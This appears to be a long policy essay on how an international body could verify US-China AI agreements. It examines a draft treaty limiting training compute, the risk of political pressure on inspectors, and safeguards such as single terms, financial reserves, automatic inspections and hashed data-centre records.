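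An incident channel carries only what a government decides to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, also calls for reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report. These measures would be useful, but they would not let either country check the other's account.

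The channel is also exposed to issue linkage, because Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. They are responsible for a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. No evidence shows that either man has made cooperation on AI incidents depend on tariffs, but either could raise both issues with the same counterpart.

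The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI but no AI inspectors. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and its 40 experts assess published evidence on AI's risks and benefits. They cannot enter a data centre or demand a company's records. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. In September 2026, a group of leaders called for a UN body that could verify compliance, which would need much greater powers than the panel has.

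The United States and China disagree about whether any such organisation should exist. In late 2025 Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). At the Shenzhen summit a year later, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

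### A draft limit on training

Researchers have nevertheless drafted agreements detailed enough to show who would control the findings. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American organisation considers superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, likely to cause human extinction. The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

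The draft limits the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. These are the individual arithmetic steps that the computer performs. The limits work as follows:

- Developers may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they need approval before they start and may use only techniques on an approved list.
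- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would ban a run only a quarter as large.

Inspectors cannot count operations on computers they have not found, so the draft also bans clusters of more than 16 high-end AI chips outside monitored sites. The limit is measured in Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would be almost useless for a banned run. But it would pass 10²² in just over a week, so the requirement to seek approval would depend much more on honest reporting.

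The limits would also loosen over time if nobody updated them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had originally needed nine times as much computation. The draft restricts AI research partly to prevent this. If the restrictions failed, a state that wanted a weaker limit could get one just by blocking an update, without having to win a vote like the one on shipping emissions.

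### A council of two

Under Article III, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could later admit others. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections. It would also appoint, and could recall, the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which would correspond to the OPCW or IAEA secretariat. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

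These rules would make it almost impossible to establish a violation by either founder against its will. The Council has to approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so under Article III as it stands, China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking a challenge inspection at the OPCW takes a three-quarters majority. In terms of the earlier model, a founder accused of a violation would need only its own vote to block an inspection.

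The Director-General would be harder to dismiss than José Bustani was, because dismissal would presumably need the consent of both countries. But the four-year term is renewable only once, and renewal would also need both countries' consent. A Director-General who wanted a second term would therefore have to avoid displeasing either government. Members of the WTO's Appellate Body were in a similar position after the United States blocked Seung Wha Chang's reappointment, since they could not count on their own.

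Both countries would also control the money. Only Council members would pay assessed contributions, on a scale they would set themselves. If they split the cost evenly, either could halve the technical body's income by not paying. Either could also refuse to agree to a budget, without breaking any obligation to pay.

The technical body would still make important decisions. Under the draft, anyone who exceeded the limits without the body's authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so a ruling on whether it had authorised a run would come close to a finding of guilt. The body could also exempt uses such as medical technology, if the Director-General considered them safe, and let developers carry out large runs despite the ban. Such exemptions could be very valuable, so governments and companies would have good reason to lobby for them.

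The Director-General's most independent power is to change the limits at once when waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. It is unclear whether a member could use its veto during those 30 days. If it could not, the Director-General could at least stop a dangerous run temporarily while the two governments argued.

Other countries would have much less protection. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from inspectors at the training site who represent the American and Chinese governments, and either inspector could withhold approval or demand changes. If Washington or Beijing wanted a trade concession, it could hold up an Indian or French company's application without requiring its inspector to give a false technical opinion.

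### The institute's earlier design

An earlier draft treaty from the same institute resembled the chemical weapons system much more closely. It would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, an elected council and a technical secretariat.

| Question | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, at first |
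| Is there a conference of all members? | Yes; it adopts the budget, elects council members and considers compliance | No |
| Who approves a challenge inspection? | A majority of the council | Both countries |
| Who appoints or recalls the Director-General? | Two-thirds of the council | Both countries |
| Who can keep an emergency change to the limits after 30 days? | A majority of the council | Both countries |
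| Who pays? | All members | Council members only |

The five permanent members would have had no veto. Eight of the 15 council members could have approved an inspection in China or the United States over that country's objection. Ten votes would have been enough to dismiss a Director-General, so six states could have blocked a dismissal.

This design could produce a finding against a great power, but it would also give the great powers votes they could buy. The ten elected states would serve for two years, like the temporary Security Council members in Kuziemko and Werker's aid study. An accused council member would have to keep seven others from supporting an inspection to stop it, and some of those seven would be allies who needed no persuasion.

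The earlier draft would spread the budget more widely, but perhaps not by much. It based contributions on the UN scale, with a minimum and maximum for each member. On the scale for 2025–2027, the United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 per cent. Either could still threaten the secretariat with a serious shortfall.

### The case for giving the great powers control

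Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China. They expect powerful states to join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. They also think a small council could change the rules faster as the technology develops.

Their other argument is that neither country would have to trust the technical body. Each would keep its own intelligence services and do its own verification, and the body would give both countries information about declared training runs. They cite American–Soviet and American–Russian missile treaties, in which each side checked the other and no international secretariat ruled on compliance.

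Having the two founders, the United States and China, each rely on their own inspectors is a good way to protect them from findings corrupted by the other. If China relies on Chinese inspectors, an American threat to the Director-General's budget will not distort the findings it uses. A council of two also leaves no undecided small states to bribe. The earlier draft has no comparable answer to the objection that Washington and Beijing would refuse to join a body that could outvote them, and neither government's present policy suggests that it would accept such a body.

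The arrangement is much less useful when the two founders disagree. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, one of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. No neutral body could settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. An AI agreement could fail in the same way, but the failure would affect many more members. The draft expects them to join in sanctions and other measures against violators, so they would have to choose between an American account and a Chinese one.

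Independent inspectors proved their value to such states in March 2003, when the IAEA showed that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases were forged. The technical body might be able to do the same, but its Director-General would work for the government that had supplied the documents. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is slight because the Board has 35 members and found Iran non-compliant by majority vote.

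The two founders could also bargain over violations. If American intelligence found an illegal training run in China, Washington might keep quiet in return for tariff cuts or rare earth supplies. Each country would have reason to accept such a deal if it had something to hide. Other members would probably never learn of the violation.

### Chips, cloud services and models

Any state could use tariffs and aid to try to influence an AI verification body, but states that control the AI supply chain would have other means. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips that few companies can make, and the American government already decides which of these chips other countries may buy. It lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence but withholds better ones. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met, it also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according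 to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The new rules, to which China objected, cover Chinese organisations that rent computing power in data centres abroad.

An official can delay an export licence for months without giving a reason, and can cite national security if anyone asks. That would make pressure much harder to prove than it was in the shipping vote. An investigator would have to compare how officials treated similar applications from countries that voted differently.

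Withholding chips would work best against countries with no other supplier. It would work less well against China, which Bessent said had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, although he thought it was many years behind. As Chinese chips improve, China could also offer them as a reward to governments that the United States had cut off.

The draft agreement would make access to chips even more valuable. Only members could own or operate the chips that might lead to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering AI infrastructure to states that join. Rewarding a state for joining a treaty is not improper, but a founder would be applying indirect pressure if it made the same supplies depend on how a member judged a suspected violation.

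A government could put pressure on the verification body itself through cloud services and frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The body's staff would need computing power to examine training records, and might want a frontier model to help them read millions of lines of code. If they rented either from a company in an inspected country, that country's government could order the company to cut them off. The International Criminal Court moved its office computers off Microsoft software because it feared a similar cutoff. The verification body could buy its own computers, but a frontier model would be harder to replace, and staff could hardly rely on one when assessing the company that built it.

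### Trade secrets and scarce inspectors

A state that wanted to keep inspectors out could legitimately cite the need to protect commercial secrets. The draft requires a developer seeking approval to show the technical body all its training code and data, which may be its most valuable assets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information. American and Chinese government inspectors would also be present, so a company would have to admit people who worked for its main foreign competitor's government.

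The IAEA faced a similar difficulty with Iran, which feared that inspections could help an attacker choose targets. That concern may be genuine and still serve as an excuse to refuse access. The draft would let staff see the material under supervision, log every access and forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices. It also discourages the developer from refusing, because the technical body can deny permission for a run if it cannot see enough. This is a real improvement on the IAEA's position in Iran, but it would do nothing about a run the developer never declared.

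Few people outside the AI companies could carry out these inspections. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. Inspectors would need many of the same skills. A body that recruited from the companies would employ people who might own shares in them or hope to return. A company could influence an inspector with the prospect of a well-paid job, and its government would not have to make any threat or offer.

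If the body borrowed experts from governments instead of hiring its own, it would risk admitting spies, as UNSCOM did in Iraq. The agreement might make hiring easier, since a ban on advanced AI research would leave many researchers looking for work. These researchers would know what to look for, but they would be inspecting former colleagues.

### American pressure on European enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, comes closest to doing the work of an AI verification body. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask for access to its source code. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission regulates companies and does not judge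 whether states have kept an agreement, but most of the leading Western providers are American, and the US government has argued on their behalf.

In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on access to American chips for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers that they would have to change their digital rules if they wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. In December, after the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital legislation, from entering the country.

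These were public statements and acts by senior officials, so the evidence of issue linkage is strong. The American government replies that the EU's rules single out American companies. In effect, the rules do fall heavily on American companies, which are five of the seven that the EU's Digital Markets Act covers most strictly. The EU answers that the rules depend on a company's size and that it has a sovereign right to regulate its own market.

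The evidence that the threats changed a decision is much weaker. The best-documented effect is a short delay. Reuters reported in early September 2025 that the Commission had put off fining Google over its advertising business while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google 2.95 billion euros a few days later, and Trump threatened to retaliate. The trade negotiations apparently affected when the Commission acted, but no earlier draft shows that they affected its conclusion or the size of the fine.

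The delay also shows how pressure on a regulator can come from within. Commissioners adopt major decisions together, and one of them negotiates tariffs with Washington. He can argue for postponing a fine because of its timing, without disputing the evidence against the company.

None of these cases concerned a general-purpose AI model, and no one has shown that American pressure changed a decision about one. The EU did postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission proposed that delay in November 2025, when American pressure was intense, but European companies had also asked for it and the technical standards were not ready. The postponement left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place.

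## Ways to protect an AI verification body's findings

The officials who wrote an AI verification body's findings would depend on governments for their jobs, budget and access to data centres. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for a panel that would examine who controls AI companies, tests the panel's independence by asking who can remove its members and who pays them. These questions are a good start for a body that inspects states, but they do not cover pressure on delegates, suppliers or the timing of reports. The body's founders could write a safeguard against each of these into the treaty.

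### A single term and dismissal for cause

States cannot threaten to block the reappointment of a director-general who can serve only one term, of perhaps seven years. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights sit automatically on cases against the states that nominated them. Stiansen (2022), in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, found that the court's 2010 switch to single terms significantly reduced the judges' tendency to favour those states.

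*Shaping the Bench*, a study of reappointments to the EU's Court of Justice, disputes the belief that renewable terms weaken independence. Governments do drop judges for their ideology, even though the judges vote in secret. But most judges keep their posts, partly because governments value judges whose colleagues have chosen them for influential positions. An inspectorate has one head, with no peers to make such a choice, so the case for a single non-renewable term is stronger there.

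Governments may also reward a loyal judge with another appointment afterwards, as Stiansen points out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*. The treaty could bar a former director-general from working for a member government or an AI company for several years, and provide a pension in the meantime. A long single term also makes the first appointment more valuable, which gives states more reason to look for a sympathetic candidate. American diplomats believed they had found one in Amano.

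A single term would not have protected Bustani, because the members dismissed him before his term ended. He needed a rule that they could remove him only for listed misconduct, and only after an independent panel had heard his defence. The ILO Administrative Tribunal later required much the same, but he had already lost his job. The head of an AI verification body should therefore stay in post until the panel rules, and the treaty should make the ruling binding. *Casenote*, a commentary on the Bustani judgment, notes that an organisation's chief officer is more than an employee. Members could use this to argue that a court should not review their loss of confidence in the officer. A determined majority could still strip the post of its powers, but that would take longer than a vote of no confidence.

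### Money paid in advance

A reserve would have weakened the reported American threat to the OPCW's budget in 2002. If a contributor pays a share *s* of the budget and the body holds a reserve worth *r* years of spending, the body can maintain its normal spending for *r*/*s* years after that contributor stops paying. With one year's spending in reserve, the OPCW could have managed for about four and a half years without the American contribution, which was 22 per cent of the budget, or for about two years if Japan had also stopped paying. With the same reserve, an AI body funded equally by two governments could manage for two years if one of them stopped paying.

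Founding states would have to fund the reserve at the start, when they most want an agreement. A state could then try to block the next budget or freeze the account. To guard against a blocked budget, the treaty can provide that the previous year's budget renews automatically whenever members fail to agree on a new one. To guard against a freeze, the International Criminal Court's trouble with banks suggests keeping the money in several countries and currencies, preferably at central banks.

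A reserve would not have helped Ban Ki-moon, because the threatened cuts would have hit aid programmes for children, not the staff who compiled his list. AI agreements could create the same weakness. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests attracting members by sharing safe applications of AI, as the IAEA and the OPCW support peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. If the inspectorate ran those programmes, a donor could threaten to cut their funding to get a finding changed, so a separate organisation should run them.

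### Reports before votes

The treaty could require inspectors to publish their technical report on a fixed date, before delegates debate it. A deadline would have made it much harder for China to offer the UN's human rights chief a visit in return for delaying a report, as unnamed sources said it did. A requirement to attach any outside expert opinion the inspectors had asked for would have made the OPCW publish what the German toxicologists said about Douma.

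*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA's claim to legitimacy weakens whenever its results enter political processes dominated by great powers. Early publication lets anyone compare what the inspectors found with what the delegates did about it, though it cannot keep the results out of politics. A state would respond by pressing the secretariat while officials were still drafting, or by claiming that the whole report was a trade secret. The verification body's founders should therefore agree in advance on a minimum that inspectors must always publish, such as the estimated size of a training run, the margin of error and any refusal of access.

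A stronger rule would let a finding stand unless members vote to reject it. The World Trade Organization has long had a version of this. If nobody appeals a panel's ruling, the members adopt it unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to. But appointments to the Appellate Body still needed consensus, and the United States got around the rule by blocking them. An AI treaty would have to protect appointments as well as findings.

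The size of the required majority also matters. Even if the Yemen inquiry had continued by default, the 21 governments that opposed renewal in 2021 could have ended it by a majority of votes cast, since only 18 voted in favour. They would have failed if ending it had required 24 votes, a majority of all 47 members. Postponing a finding should require the same majority as rejecting it. Otherwise, states would adjourn instead, as they did over shipping emissions.

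This rule favours the inspectors even when they are wrong. An accused state would need a quick appeal to technical experts who had no part in the original inspection.

### Inspections without an accuser

A challenge inspection requires one government to be willing to accuse another. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) says that governments have historically not requested one when the violator had a powerful patron. It proposes starting inspections automatically when data on electricity, chip exports or cloud services look abnormal. The chemical weapons treaty has no such trigger. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation after the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. An automatic trigger might have started one, though inspectors would still have needed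 safe access to a war zone.

States would argue over where to set the triggers, and a state that wanted to cheat could keep its activity below them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. A site with half that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, in less than two and a half days at full speed.

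Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites will be the first method to become unworkable. Monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips should remain workable for longer, because only a few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. Existing chips are harder to track, since hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips have no known owner. Automatic triggers are therefore a good safeguard only for sites that inspectors know about.

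A state could also set off false alarms at harmless sites to exhaust the inspectors or make them look hostile. The body could limit the damage by responding in steps, first with a question, then with a demand for records, and only then with a visit.

### Protection for staff and suppliers

Members could promise in the treaty not to punish the body's staff for their official work by freezing their assets, refusing them visas or prosecuting them. Such a promise could not have protected the International Criminal Court from the United States, which never joined the court. But if the United States helped found an AI body, the promise would bind it, at least until it left.

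Practical arrangements would have helped the court more. Before anyone threatened it, an AI verification body could secure its bank accounts and computers and insure its staff through member governments. Members could also agree to compensate suppliers that lost business for serving it, though that might not be enough to keep a bank that needs access to dollars.

Companies can influence inspectors with job offers, just as governments can with threats. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment already makes it lose experienced people. Permanent contracts and better pay would make a company's offer less tempting. A ban on joining an inspected company soon after leaving the verification body would also help,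 although it would make recruitment harder.

### Several sources of evidence

The IAEA compares what a state declares with what IAEA inspectors collect and with other information, including news reports, satellite images and tips from governments. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) attributes much of the verification system's success to this cross-checking. She thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database of AI-related news, patents and chip shipments without any government's consent. A compulsory inventory of each data centre's hardware is much less feasible because it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

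Technical inspection alone has missed important violations. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of secret nuclear programmes in Iraq in 1991 and later in Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside checks on software and hardware.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence). The other three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. If the layers were fully independent and each had an even chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But a government that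 frightened every employee into silence could disable both the whistleblowers and the interviews, leaving four layers and raising the chance of a miss to one in 16. Founders should therefore choose sources that a state cannot silence all at once with a single threat.

### Records that every party can check

Technical verification can protect a finding because it lets several governments hold proof of the same evidence. It relies on hashes, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a slight change to the file gives a different one. Working out the file from its hash is impractical. An operator can therefore hand over hashes without revealing trade secrets, and cannot later substitute other data unnoticed.

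*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a whole data centre, in a design where neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Devices on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world would hash the traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors would later pick records at random, and the operator would have to send the originals to a secure facility, where computers would check them and rerun the declared work. Optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, would let the operator see everything the devices sent to the inspectors.

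If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks will find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site handles.

A director-general who wanted to hide a violation would then have to contradict records whose hashes several governments already held. The secretariat could also hash its own drafts and deposit the hashes with a tribunal. Investigators could later check whether a report had changed after a call from a minister, which nobody could do for the Xinjiang assessment.

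The design would catch the results of secret work as they left the data centre, but not the work itself, and someone would have to guard the building against hidden cables and radios. It would not help with sites inspectors did not know about. No one has built the device, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration version in a few months.

### What works in 2026

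The simplest methods are available now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that controlled the staff. Interviews and intelligence have the same weakness, and intelligence is also especially hard for other countries to check.

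*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) identifies methods that could be in place in about a year for checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald designed the methods for American export controls but think they could also help monitor international agreements. Some would need strong protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip report a false location.

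Engineers are testing more ambitious tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the company's pilot system for rerunning declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has equipped H100 servers with verification devices for a government-funded team to attack, and the team publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has an incentive to be optimistic, but Lucid's arrangement is a good way to test whether the devices work.

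Most of the methods that would reveal the least to inspectors are still being researched. Baker and colleagues expected a determined state to get round both chip-based checks and external devices until engineers had made substantial progress. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. The 2026 pilots are an advance, but they used a rack of servers, which is very different from a data centre with 100,000 chips and a hostile owner.

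### What a measurement cannot settle

Even with perfect records, governments would still have to make decisions. Cankaya and colleagues distinguish capturing evidence from checking that the records are accurate and that the computations were legal. Baker and colleagues add that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of operations does not establish that it is safe. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI chips with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. The same chips can train a medical model or one that designs cyberweapons.

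Suppose every party agrees that a company used 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations, 5 per cent above the draft's limit. The parties could still dispute whether the company miscalculated, whether it stopped only because someone noticed, and whether there were two separate runs, each below the limit. A state under suspicion would concentrate its lobbying on these questions, so the treaty should settle as many as possible in advance by defining a single run, fixing a margin of error and defining a breach without reference to intent. Delegates would then consider intent only when choosing a penalty.

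### International inspectors or rival ones

Two teams have used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University to study who verifies compliance with arms control agreements. The database contains 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, in 31 agreements by one team's count and 33 by the other's. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements. The split between mutual inspection and other arrangements was more even in multilateral agreements.

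| Who inspects in multilateral agreements | Share of mechanisms |
|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 53 per cent |
| A body that the treaty created | 26 per cent |
| An existing outside body | 21 per cent |

Institutions carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they ran only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Negotiators have evidently preferred a third party for the most hostile inspections. But the sample is small, and the counts show how agreements divided the work, not how well it went. The number of members also explains part of the pattern, because two states can easily inspect each other, while 20 states would need arrangements between 190 pairs.

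The teams drew different lessons. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements and government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for the long term. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead want a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, that would monitor remotely and continuously and make visits when remote monitoring is not enough. They found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

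Mutual inspection has worked between rivals. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Like the two-founder AI draft, this arrangement protected each side's findings from the other but gave third countries no neutral account.

An AI agreement could use both national teams and international inspectors. They would receive the same hashes and take part in the same visits, but write separate reports. If one government pressed the international inspectors to soften their report, its rival would have the records to expose the change. A real drawback is that more people would have access to sensitive sites. The treaty should also forbid members to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means. All ten such clauses in the database are in bilateral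 agreements, so this would be new for a multilateral one.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, also favours a combination. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary, and discusses how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It cautions that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements need more research and testing. It also discusses research that both countries can trust. Such research matters under either kind of inspection, because China would have little reason to accept readings from a device that only Americans had designed and tested.

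Some Chinese scholars outside that project also support shared records. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on Tsinghua University's website, Dong argues that a developer need not be the only one to hold tamper-evident records of what its model did.

### A suspected training run

Suppose a declared data centre in a leading member state has 8,000 H100 chips, which the operator says only answer customers' requests. Power meters show that the chips have run near full load for three weeks. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they would have performed about 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations, almost six times the draft's training limit. Answering requests also uses operations, so the readings are suspicious but do not prove that the chips were used for training.

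Under a council with vetoes, the accused state can block an inspection, leaving inspectors with only the meter readings and whatever a rival's intelligence agency chooses to give them. In a protected design, the readings trigger a visit automatically. The state can still refuse entry, but if the traffic recorders work, other members already hold hashes of all the data that left the site. If inspectors ask for 3,200 records and the operator cannot produce matching data for four of them, lost files could be the reason, so the inspectors would also ask to interview engineers and check the chips' serial numbers.

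The secretariat then assesses the evidence it has. A director-general who needs both founders' consent for a second term has good reason to call the readings inconclusive, and may sincerely believe they are after the state has kept the inspectors out. In the protected design, the director-general serves a single term and must publish the report within a fixed period, such as 60 days. The accused state has time to respond before publication. It might show that a fault inflated the readings, or that the missing records were lost when a disk failed. The report would have to include the state's explanation and any dissent among the inspectors.

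If the accused state has a veto on the council, it can block any finding. Its rival may not even ask for one if it can get a tariff cut in return for silence. A protected council might have 15 members and give the accused no vote. If confirming a breach required a majority of the other 14, the accused could prevent it by persuading seven to abstain. If the finding stands unless a majority rejects it, the accused needs eight governments to vote publicly against a technical report that their own experts can check. It could still buy or threaten some of them, but they would find that vote much harder to explain at home than an abstention.

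The first council publishes nothing, and the public learns of the case only if someone leaks it. In the protected design, other governments can base sanctions or a refusal to sell chips on a published finding. The accused state may retaliate against them, and if it has a permanent seat on the Security Council, it can veto any binding measures there. Wasil notes that after the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights, stricter measures failed in the Security Council because Russia supported the Syrian government. The protected design would make the violation much harder to hide, but it could not force a great power to delete the model.

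### The risk of losing the most important members

A great power that foresaw this sequence might refuse to join. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that states will want a plausible way out of an AI agreement because their view of the technology may change quickly, and that an agreement that preserves too little sovereignty makes violations more likely. He recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. That is short for a treaty, but about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

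Such an exit would also suit a state that expected an adverse finding. Inspectors would have to finish within the notice period, which is one reason for a 60-day deadline. The treaty should keep a departing member's duties in force until the notice period ends.

Weak verification can drive members away too. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, one of the Trump administration's complaints was that the inspection provisions were inadequate. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, rejecting an agreement with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Politicians who dislike an agreement for other reasons may use verification as an excuse. But if Sacks means what he says, a body that China could not control would be more attractive to Washington, provided Washington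 accepted that it could not control the body either.

A great power gives up little by accepting reserves, single terms and shared records, unless it plans to cheat or bully the staff. It gives up much more by accepting automatic inspections and findings that it cannot veto. Scher and colleagues accepted vetoes to secure both founders' membership. A reasonable compromise would let the founders veto penalties and changes to the limits, but not inspections or the publication of facts. If either government refused that compromise, mutual inspection with shared records would still be better than an international body that could report only what both founders allowed.
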